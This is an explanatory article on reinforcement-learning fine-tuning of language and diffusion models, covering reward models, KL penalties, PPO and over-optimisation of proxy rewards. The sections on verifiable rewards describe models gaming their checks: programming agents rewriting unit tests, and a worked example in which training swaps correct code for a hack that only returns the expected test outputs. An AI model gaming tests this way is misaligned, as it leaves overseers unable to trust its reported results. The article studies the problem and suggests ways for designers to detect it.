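# Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language and diffusion models, and the over-optimisation of rewards

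## What is being trained, and what over-optimisation means

Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning is a late stage in building a generative model, after the model has learned to write text or draw images by imitating a large collection of examples. The model produces outputs, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The rule may be a formula, a program, or a second neural network that predicts what people will like. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit the version based on human judgements with a central role in assistants such as OpenAI's InstructGPT. The score usually only approximates what people want. With enough training, it can keep rising while the outputs get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

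### Two kinds of generator

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The sampler draws one, appends it, and repeats. The probability of a whole passage *s* is therefore a product:

p(s) = p(s₁) · p(s₂ | s₁) · p(s₃ | s₁, s₂) · …

The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so anyone who has the network can compute exactly how likely it was to write that reply.

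A diffusion model works on the whole image at once. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a training image x₀ and blend it with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t runs from 1 to T, so the last blend is nearly pure noise. A network estimates ε from x_t and t, and training reduces the squared error of the estimate. To make a new image, the sampler starts with pure noise and runs the steps backwards. At each step it removes some of the estimated noise and, except at the last step, adds a little fresh noise. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the prompt.

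Ho and colleagues used 1,000 steps. Song, Meng and Ermon produced good samples 10 to 50 times faster in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020). *Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (2024) showed images made in at most four passes through the network.

Nobody can compute the exact probability of a finished diffusion image, because too many noise paths lead to it. With the usual samplers, though, each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian whose centre the network computes, so the probability of that step is easy to calculate. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) bases its method on this fact. The same fact means that the reinforcement-learning term "policy", a rule that assigns probabilities to the next move, applies to both language models, where the move is a token, and diffusion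 models, where it is a denoising step.

### Why imitation misses the target

Ordinary training maximises likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make the training examples as probable as possible. That objective misses much of what people care about. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that it does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to reproduce bad human examples along with good ones.

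Image models show the same gap. Ho and colleagues trained one network on a proper bound on likelihood and another on a simplified loss. The first described the data slightly more efficiently, at 3.70 bits per dimension against 3.75, but its pictures were much worse, with an FID of 13.51 against 3.17 (FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better). Some goals also hardly appear in the data. Black and colleagues give the example of file size, which captions almost never mention, so a prompt can't be used to get an image that compresses to few bytes.

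The obvious remedy is to train on the goal directly, but gradient descent requires information about how a small change to each parameter affects the objective, and many goals don't provide it. For text, the problem arises at the sampling step. A small change to the parameters shifts the token probabilities smoothly, but the sampled token either stays the same or jumps to a different one. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, ran into this problem with BLEU, a translation score that counts overlapping word sequences and has no derivative.

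Images consist of continuous numbers, so with image models only the scorer can interrupt the gradient. Some scorers have no usable gradient. A JPEG encoder rounds its numbers and returns a whole number of bytes, a software test returns pass or fail, and a person's verdict has no formula. A neural network that rates images does have a gradient, but a method that needs only the score can treat the network as a black box.

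What rescues the project is that the *average* score is smooth in the parameters even when the score is not:

J(θ) = Σ p_θ(y) · r(y), summed over all outputs y

Changing the parameters θ changes the probability of each output y but not its score r(y). The sum has too many terms to compute by brute force. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, near the low end of the range Ranzato and colleagues considered, a ten-word sentence already has 10⁴⁰ possible forms. Reinforcement learning instead uses a policy gradient to estimate, from a batch of samples and their scores, how to change θ to increase the sum.

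### Learned rewards and oracle rewards

When the score has to reflect human taste, designers usually train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a number. People find it easier to compare two outputs than to grade one, so the training data consist of pairs. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring one output depends only on the difference between the two scores. Stiennon and colleagues turn it into this loss for each pair:

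loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

Liu and colleagues take a pair of answers from a public dataset, in which someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the longer answer. Suppose a reward model scores the longer answer 2.0 and the shorter one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, σ(1.5) is about 0.818, and the loss is −ln 0.818, or 0.201. Equal scores would give a loss of 0.693. Swapping the scores would raise the loss to 1.701, and training would push them strongly towards the right order.

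Adding 10 to both scores changes none of this, because pairwise data fix only the differences between scores. The absolute level of a learned reward therefore means nothing by itself. The pair also doesn't show why the second answer won. It was more up to date, but it was also longer and more politely hedged, and the loss favours any feature that separates winners from losers. The labels are noisy too. In the summarisation project of Stiennon and colleagues, hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

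An oracle reward is one that a formula or program computes exactly, rather than one that is estimated. Examples are the JPEG size of a 512-by-512 image and whether an output passes a test. An exact reward can still be the wrong target. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, observe that a checker that scores only final answers gives the same reward to a sound derivation and to a guess with invented reasoning attached.

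The true reward is the quality the designers want, and the proxy reward is the number that training actually maximises. File size can be both if the designers want only small image files, but it is only a proxy if they also want the images to show the animal in the prompt. Since the true reward is usually impossible or expensive to measure, experimenters often use a stand-in called a gold reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled the comparisons used to train smaller proxy models, and it graded the results but did not supply the reward during training. Because a gold reward can differ from the true reward, Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation measures instead of treating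 it as an oracle.

### Measuring how far the model has moved

Before fine-tuning begins, engineers keep a frozen copy of the generator, the reference model. The usual measure of drift away from it is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

Here π is the trained model, and the sum again runs over all outputs. The sum is the average, over outputs drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

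Take a prompt with only three possible replies, A, B and C. The reference model produces them with probabilities 0.500, 0.450 and 0.050, and after some training the figures are 0.831, 0.045 and 0.124. Then

KL = 0.831 ln(0.831/0.500) + 0.045 ln(0.045/0.450) + 0.124 ln(0.124/0.050)
= 0.422 − 0.104 + 0.113 = 0.43 nats

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match. It isn't symmetric, and swapping the two distributions in this example gives 0.74. It becomes infinite if the trained model can produce an output that has zero probability under the reference model. Real generators have far too many possible outputs to compute the full sum, so engineers estimate it from samples.

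### Over-optimisation

The same three replies are enough to produce over-optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) assigns replies A, B and C true qualities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0 on an irrelevant feature. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the quality plus 0.4 times the irrelevant score. This gives 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the worst reply narrowly gets the highest reward.

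Now train with a KL penalty, which subtracts β times the KL divergence from the reward. The best achievable policy multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A smaller β means a weaker brake. With the starting probabilities from the KL example, the results are:

| β | A | B | C | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
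| (reference model) | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.558 | 0.740 |
| 0.05 | 0.831 | 0.045 | 0.124 | 0.43 | 0.616 | 0.824 |
| 0.02 | 0.786 | 0.001 | 0.214 | 0.66 | 0.624 | 0.793 |
| 0.01 | 0.575 | 0.000 | 0.425 | 0.99 | 0.628 | 0.688 |
| 0.005 | 0.155 | 0.000 | 0.845 | 2.21 | 0.637 | 0.477 |

At first, training mostly shifts probability away from B, which is worse than A on both proxy reward and true quality, so both rise. Once B has gone, the only way to gain more proxy reward is to replace A with C. Each replacement raises the proxy reward by 0.02 and lowers true quality by 0.5. The proxy seems reasonable over the reference model's own outputs, where its correlation with true quality is 0.72, but it overrates C, which the reference model gives one time in twenty.

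Over-optimisation in the strict sense occurs below the β = 0.05 row, where the proxy reward rises and the true reward falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines it as the regime in which raising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward. Wahi describes the same event between two successive points in training, where the average proxy reward Ĵ increases while the average true reward J decreases. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, and later writers have sorted the ways it comes true into four kinds.

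A proxy that rises faster than true quality doesn't meet the strict definition if true quality is also rising, because the outputs are still improving, though by less than the score suggests. The definition depends only on whether each one rises or falls, which avoids the problem of units. "Faster" depends on units, since the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary and its scale need not match that of true quality. In Wahi's example, the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. It gives every output the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting harder on it does no harm.

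Over-optimisation also differs from poor prediction on held-out data (comparisons kept back from the reward model's training), which describes a reward model before anyone has optimised against it. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons scored barely better than chance. Above that level, they found only weak evidence that two reward models with equal held-out loss are equally robust to optimisation. In simulated control tasks, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports reward models that differed markedly in how well they predicted preferences but led to policies of similar performance. Held-out tests typically use the same sort of outputs as the training data, and optimisation moves the generator away from those outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly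 distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones by the same measure, whereas an over-optimised model earns more proxy reward even on new prompts, and the problem lies in the proxy reward itself.

Reward hacking is the looser term, and Wang and colleagues list over-optimisation among its synonyms and related terms. Separating the two is more useful. Over-optimisation describes how the proxy and true reward curves move, while reward hacking describes how the score got high, by exploiting a flaw in the proxy without doing what the designers intended. Hacking can occur without a decline in true reward. Wahi reports a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one of an AI judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision at finding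 defects did not change.

Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. In its example, a cleaning robot should value three rooms equally, but its proxy counts only the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1, while cleaning only the other two rooms earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. Nearly every practical proxy is hackable by this definition, whether or not training ever finds the bad policy.

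*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as occurring only when the proxy correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that policy's level. The first condition excludes rewards nobody would have chosen, such as the true reward with its sign flipped, and the second excludes results that are only mediocre. If the base policy is the reference model, the model in the table's β = 0.02 row is over-optimised but not hacked, because its true reward of 0.793 is past the peak but still higher than that of the reference model, from which training started.

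## Rewards computed by a formula or a program

Scores that a formula or program can compute are the cheapest rewards, because they need no human labellers and cost very little per output. Researchers have used them to train models for translation, summarisation, chat, molecule generation and programming, with results ranging from useless to very good.

### Word overlap with a reference

BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, from single words up to runs of four, also occur in a reference translation. It marks down outputs that are shorter than the reference:

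BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4), where BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise

Here p_n is the fraction of the output's n-word sequences that match, c is the length of the output and r is the length of the reference. ROUGE, used mostly for summaries, measures how much of the reference the output recovers. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts two-word sequences, and ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

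Ranzato and colleagues trained networks on BLEU and ROUGE-2 with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method that makes the words of an above-average output more likely and those of a below-average output less likely. They could not get REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time from a random network, so their algorithm, MIXER, starts from one already trained by imitation. At first MIXER uses the reward to train only the last two or three words of each sentence. It then extends this span a few words at a time until it covers the whole sentence.

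MIXER raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on German-to-English translation, and ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 on headline writing. Ranzato and colleagues reported no human ratings, but they did score each headline model on the metric it had not been trained on. Training on BLEU raised BLEU from 8.16 to 9.32 and ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 15.1, but training on ROUGE-2 lowered BLEU to 5.80. This is probably because ROUGE-2, as they computed it, measures only recall and so does not penalise surplus words.

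*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) tested the same idea with human judges. BLEU works badly on single sentences because a sentence with no matching four-word sequence scores zero. The paper therefore used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts all sequences of one to four words and takes the smaller of precision (the share of the output's sequences that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's sequences that match the output).

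Suppose the reference is "the drug does not help patients". The output "the drug does help patients" contains 14 sequences, and 9 of them match the reference's 18, so its precision is 0.64, its recall is 0.50 and its GLEU is 0.50. The output "patients get no benefit from the drug" is a correct paraphrase, but only 4 of its 22 sequences match and it scores 0.18, so the output with the opposite meaning gets nearly three times the reward.

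Reinforcement learning raised the BLEU score of Google's best English-to-French translation system, a combination of eight models, from 40.35 to 41.16. People fluent in both languages then rated 500 translations from 0 to 6. The average rating was 4.46 before reinforcement learning and 4.44 after. Human translations averaged 4.82.

Wu and colleagues offered three possible reasons why human ratings did not rise with BLEU: too few sentences were rated, the BLEU gain was too small for people to notice, or BLEU did not match quality. The raters also scored translations from the best phrase-based system, an older kind of translator, which got 37.0 on BLEU and 3.87 from the raters. Before reinforcement learning, the neural system scored 3.35 points higher on BLEU and 0.59 points higher with the raters. At that rate, another 0.81 of BLEU should have added roughly 0.14 to the rating. The rating instead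 fell by 0.02, which is too little to count as over-optimisation, but the team saw no reason to do the extra training and left it out of their tests on production data.

Paulus and colleagues (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found clear damage. They trained a news summariser in three ways and had five people rate each of 100 summaries from 1 to 10. Their ROUGE scores balance recall against precision, so padding lowers them.

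| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on the reward alone raised ROUGE scores but lowered both human ratings. The summaries tended to end in fragments. One, about a motor race, ended "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It still scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the imitation-trained model's summary of the same article. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

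Training on the imitation loss alongside the reward repaired the damage, because that loss penalises the model for losing the ability to write ordinary sentences. Google's training also included a small imitation term, which may be why its translations did not deteriorate. Changing the reward also helps. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) reports significantly better human ratings for relevance after training on a combination of metrics that gave ROUGE-L less weight. Stiennon and colleagues later found ROUGE's limits without any training, by using it to pick the best of n summaries.

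### Better metrics and better references

One response to these results was to replace word counting with a metric that tracks meaning. BLEURT is a neural network that learned to predict human ratings of translations, which makes it closer to a reward model than to an oracle reward. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, fine-tuned translators on it without a policy gradient. For each sentence, the model proposes ten translations, and the loss compares only the ones with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores:

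loss = max( 0, α · (R_best − R_worst) − s_best + s_worst )

R is the BLEURT score and s is the model's own score for the translation. The loss falls to zero once the model scores the better translation above the worse one by a margin proportional to the difference in reward.

For Japanese to English, BLEURT rose from 0.154 to 0.202 and BLEU fell from 28.81 to 20.75. Human judges saw little change, although the fall in BLEU alone would have suggested that training had made the translator much worse. Shu and colleagues had three judges compare each of 50 pairs of translations and took the majority vote. On preserving meaning, the new model won 26% of comparisons and lost 29%. On fluency, it won 24% and lost 22%, and most of the rest were ties. The judges worked from an English reference and did not have to read Japanese, so they may have missed errors that the reference didn't expose.

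Shu and colleagues conclude that BLEURT is a worthwhile reward, mainly because the translations left out less of the source. Their votes support a weaker claim. Across three language pairs, the BLEURT-trained models beat the originals on meaning by 24% to 22%, while models trained on a smoothed version of BLEU beat them by 26% to 16%. The experiment does show that a model can greatly raise its score on a learned metric without producing nonsense. However, BLEURT gave very different scores to two translations that differed only in a basketball player's surname, a weakness that models might exploit with longer training.

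In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that BLEU predicted people's preferences better than its reputation suggested. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers, and had several strong language models write reference answers. They then predicted that people would prefer whichever answer had the higher BLEU score. With five references per prompt, this prediction was right 74.2% of the time, compared with roughly 76% to 78% for two large reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer.

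They then trained three models with BLEU as the reward, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several sampled answers to the same prompt with one another. The figures below are averages over four tests of instruction following, with another language model as the judge:

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
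| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward-model reward | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model on two of the trained models and slightly beat it on the third. Two co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7B models, without knowing which model had written which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%.

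Good references explain part of the success. References from strong models gave over 72% agreement with human preferences, even when Chang and colleagues used only one per prompt, while those from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than the length rule. A long answer also has many more places to match its reference than a translated sentence does. When a user asked for the world population in 2000, in both English and Ukrainian, the better answer matched the reference on the figure 6.1 billion and on the headings for the two languages, so the overlap reflected both accuracy and how well the answer followed the instruction.

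The starting model also matters. Google's translator already had little left to gain from training on BLEU, whereas Chang and colleagues started with models that wrote fluently but had little or no training in following instructions. They also trained only briefly, in a single pass over 5,000 prompts, so it is unclear whether BLEU would still work as a reward under stronger optimisation. In mathematics, BLEU agreed poorly with the reward models, probably because the same result can be written in many ways.

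### Molecules scored by predictors

Drug designers use models that propose more molecules than a laboratory can test. Some score the proposals with docking software, which estimates how well a molecule fits a target protein. *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models* (2024) shows that rewarding this score alone favours heavy, greasy molecules, which tend to dissolve badly and stick to many proteins besides the target. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* describes one way this can happen. A long, flexible carbon chain touches the protein in more places, which raises the docking score, but it also makes the molecule harder to manufacture and less able to cross cell membranes.

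Some researchers train a predictor on past laboratory results and use its output as the reward for a molecule generator. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues warned in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (2019) that generators can exploit quirks of the predictor. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeated the 2019 experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022) and disputed that explanation.

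Renz and colleagues took three sets of molecules, each with laboratory labels for activity against one protein, and split each set in half. For each set, they trained three random forests, which score a molecule by the share of decision trees that classify it as active. The first was trained on one half and supplied the reward. The second was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the third on the other half. Three search methods, none of them PPO, then looked for molecules that the first predictor scored highly. Its scores climbed, while those from the other two lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues inferred that the search was exploiting features peculiar to one predictor or its training data.

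Langevin and colleagues checked whether the predictors agreed before the search began. They held out a tenth of the molecules, added close chemical variants, and scored them with each predictor. For the protein EGFR, even molecules that scored between 0.5 and 0.6 on the predictor used as the reward scored below 0.2 on the predictor trained on the other half of the data. A search would produce the same gap just by finding more molecules like these. During optimisation, the control scores never fell below the range implied by this earlier disagreement.

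They then built two tasks in which the predictors agreed from the outset, one by pairing similar molecules across the two halves and the other by making the forests less sensitive to individual examples. The gap nearly vanished, but they had also changed the molecules that the search started from, so agreement between the predictors may not be the only cause. They also acknowledge that their analysis doesn't rule out exploitation in the original experiment.

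The dispute is about where the fault arose, and Langevin and colleagues make a good case that much of it was there before optimisation. This is useful to designers because disagreement between predictors is easy to detect in advance. But the reward was still unsound, because even when all the predictors agreed, some of the generated molecules had repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains with sulphur–sulphur bonds, which no chemist would pursue. Predictors trained on similar data can make the same errors, in which case their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

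In *Molecular Assays Simulator to Unravel Predictors Hacking in Goal-Directed Molecular Generations*, Gendreau, Turk and colleagues (2023) simulated laboratory tests with a neural network, which served as the gold reward, and trained predictors on a small sample of its results. The predictors did very well on standard accuracy measures, yet many of the molecules selected after optimisation were false positives according to the simulated tests.

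### Checked answers and unit tests

Rewards for mathematics and programming tasks seem harder to exploit. A program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against unit tests, which check that the code returns the right output for chosen inputs. Training on these rewards is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Some training recipes drop the KL penalty because their designers consider the checks reliable enough without it.

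A checker can fail a correct answer or pass a wrong one. Suppose it does these things at random, at rates a and b. Then

average reward = b + (1 − a − b) · (probability of a correct answer)

As long as a + b is below 1, random errors weaken the reward signal, but the reward still goes up whenever correct answers become more likely.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) tests this by adding random errors to unit-test verdicts during training. The model's best average score on the tests was 0.892 with both error rates at 5%, 0.869 at 30% and 0.781 at 50%. At 50%, the verdicts are random and the formula's factor (1 − a − b) is zero, so the score of 0.781 can't have come from information about which answers were correct. It most likely came from the model's existing skill, though the training also penalised badly formatted answers. Each figure is the best of many measurements from a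 single random seed, or from two runs with the same seed in the 50% case.

Random rewards have misled researchers in a similar way. Chang and colleagues cite a finding by Shao and colleagues that random rewards improved the mathematical reasoning of Qwen2.5-Math models but not of Llama or OLMo models, apparently by bringing out strategies the Qwen models already had. A rising test score in one family of models is therefore weak evidence that the models learned anything from the reward, so Chang and colleagues included the random-reward row in their own experiment. Random rewards brought no meaningful gain to one Qwen model there and harmed the other.

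The most important errors are systematic. Wang and colleagues list tool misuse among the shortcuts that outcome checks encourage, and add that programming agents can rewrite the tests. Such tricks work every time, so a model can learn them during training.

Suppose the reference model writes correct code 30% of the time, code that fails 69% of the time, and code that merely returns the expected outputs for the known tests 1% of the time. Call that last kind the hack. It always passes. Correct code passes 95% of the time, because one test occasionally times out. The best policy under a KL penalty again multiplies each reference probability by e^(r/β), which gives:

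| β | Correct code | Hack | Proxy reward (pass rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (reference model) | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.295 |
| 0.05 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 0.954 |
| 0.01 | 16.8% | 83.2% | 0.992 |

Moderate training triples the share of correct code. Further training raises the pass rate by four points but replaces most of the correct code with the hack. The checker is wrong about only 2.5% of the reference model's programs, far below the error rates that did little harm in the random-noise experiment. The errors do more harm here because all the undeserved passes come from a single strategy.

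### Checking the reward before training

Tests that take far fewer resources than a training run would have revealed most of these failures. The simplest is to write bad outputs by hand and score them: a summary ending in fragments, a translation with a missing "not", a program that prints the expected answers. If any of them scores higher than an honest attempt, the model may well learn to produce outputs like it during training. The same test applies to exact rewards that seem straightforward, such as a reward for small image files, which gives a blank picture a very high score.

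The next test is whether the score agrees with people more often than a trivial rule does, using outputs from the model about to be trained. Chang and colleagues' length rule is a good baseline, since a reward that does no better will probably train the model to write longer outputs. For a learned predictor, the designer can also train a second one on separate data and compare the two on held-out examples. This comparison should focus on the highest scores, because optimisation will favour outputs that receive them and an average over all examples can hide a large disagreement there.

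When a checker computes the reward, somebody has to read the outputs that pass. In the programming example, the hack accounts for about 3.4% of the reference model's passes. A designer who reads 30 passing programs has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no hack, and one who reads 100 has about a 3% chance. Even a sample with no hacks describes only the model before training, so somebody has to keep reading as the pass rate climbs. The tests should be stored where the model cannot edit them, and a second set of tests that never contributes to the reward can catch programs written to fit the first.

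## Training a language model with PPO

Once the designer has chosen a reward, training repeats the same cycle a few thousand times. The model answers a batch of prompts, each answer receives a score, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters. The classic way to make this adjustment is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO adds safeguards to a much simpler policy-gradient method.

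### The simple gradient

Let π_θ(y|x) be the probability that a model with parameters θ answers the prompt x with the reply y, and let r(x,y) be the reply's score. The gradient of the average score J is:

∇J = Σ r(x,y) · ∇π_θ(y|x)
= Σ π_θ(y|x) · r(x,y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x)
= the average of r(x,y) · ∇log π_θ(y|x) over replies drawn from the model

The first line holds because only the probabilities depend on θ. The second uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π. The third holds because a sum weighted by probabilities is an average, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples.

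The score-function gradient uses the reward only as a multiplier, so the software has to differentiate only the log-probability of the reply, which the network already supplies. REINFORCE is the algorithm that follows this gradient directly.

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose a model gives replies A and B equally often, and its only parameter is the log-odds of A. Then ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A scores 11 and B scores 10, the true gradient is 0.25, which slightly favours A. But a single sample gives either +5.5 or −5.0, so about half of one-sample updates are large and in the wrong direction.

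Subtracting a constant from both scores removes the problem. It leaves the average gradient unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to 1, which makes the average of ∇log π zero. With 10.5 subtracted, A gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and B gives −0.5 × −0.5 = 0.25, so either sample gives the exact gradient. A real model has too many possible replies for a constant to remove all the noise, but a good constant still reduces it a lot.

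The baseline is the number subtracted from the reward, and the remainder is the advantage, which measures how much better a reply did than expected. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Baselines suit learned rewards especially well because the absolute level of a learned reward has no meaning.

### Spreading the reward over tokens

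A reward model usually scores only the finished reply, not its separate tokens. The KL penalty is easier to divide up. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained on the combined reward

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β · log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where π_ref is the reference model. On average, the subtracted term is β times the KL divergence. Since the log-probability of a reply is a sum over its tokens, so is the log ratio, and each token can carry its own share of the penalty:

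R_t = −β · log( π_θ(y_t) / π_ref(y_t) ), plus r(x,y) if t is the last token

Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the earlier tokens. For example, if β = 0.05 and a three-token reply has a score of 2.0 and log ratios of 0.8, −0.2 and 0.4, the token rewards are −0.04, +0.01 and 1.98, which add up to 1.95. The middle token's reward is slightly positive because the trained model gives that token less probability than the reference model does. Log ratios can be negative for individual tokens, though the KL divergence itself is never negative.

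*Back to Basics* (2024) and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describe the same arrangement. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation work, plots a real example in which the end-of-text token gets a score of 4.50 and every other token has only its KL term.

Ziegler and colleagues give three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the replies varied, and it keeps them close to text on which the reward model is reliable. In their style experiments, the penalty was also part of the task. People judged only how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was, so the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. Without it, the model continued a love story with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!"

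### The value network

The final score doesn't show which tokens contributed to it, so PPO trains a value network to predict, from an unfinished reply, how much reward is still to come. This prediction gives each token its own baseline. In an example by Lambert, a reply ends with a reward of 0.73, and the predictions rise from 0.45 through 0.55 and 0.62 to 0.73. The advantage, which is the final reward minus the prediction, is therefore 0.28 at the first token and zero at the last.

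Most implementations use a more elaborate formula, generalised advantage estimation:

δ_t = R_t + γ·V_{t+1} − V_t
A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_{t+1} + (γλ)²·δ_{t+2} + …

V_t is the value network's prediction just before token t, and γ is a discount on later rewards. δ_t measures how much the expected reward changed when the model wrote that token. If λ is 1, the sum equals the reward actually received minus the prediction, which is right on average but noisy. Setting λ to 0 counts only the immediate change, which is less noisy but includes any errors the value network makes.

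PPO for language models usually uses γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. In a 48-token summary, the last δ then has a weight of 0.95⁴⁷, or about 0.09, in the first token's advantage. The early tokens' advantages depend mostly on changes in the value network's predictions, so a poor value network can push those tokens' probabilities in the wrong direction.

The value network trains alongside the policy, by reducing the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

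### The probability ratio and the clip

Writing the replies takes a lot of computing time, so engineers want several gradient steps from each batch. After the first step, however, the model is no longer the one that wrote the replies. PPO corrects for the difference by weighting each token by the ratio

ρ = π_θ(token) / π_old(token)

where π_old is the model as it stood when it wrote the batch. Reusing a batch with this weight alone can produce ruinously large updates, so PPO maximises a clipped version:

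min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1−ε or above 1+ε with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by more than 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by more than 20%, because moving the probability further no longer raises the objective. If the probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the token still contributes its full gradient, which pushes the probability back.

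Schulman and colleagues compared ways of limiting policy updates on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. PPO with clipping at ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Values of 0.1 and 0.3 gave 0.76 and 0.70, and the best alternative, a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, gave 0.74. With neither clipping nor a penalty, the average was −0.39, because training on one task left the robot far worse than random. The experiment shows that reusing data without limiting the updates can badly harm performance. However, the networks had only two layers of 64 units, so the results don't establish that 0.2 is the best setting for a language model.

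The clip also does not strictly limit how much a token's probability can change. It removes the incentive to go past the limit, but updates driven by other tokens can still push a token's probability beyond it. And because π_old is replaced after every batch, the permitted changes compound. A token whose probability rises by 20% in each of ten batches ends up 6.2 times as likely as before. Only the KL penalty, which always compares the policy with the original model, discourages this drift.

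### The settings OpenAI used

Two OpenAI projects established the method that most later work copied. Ziegler and colleagues trained models to continue stories in a given style and to summarise articles. Stiennon and colleagues focused on summarising Reddit posts.

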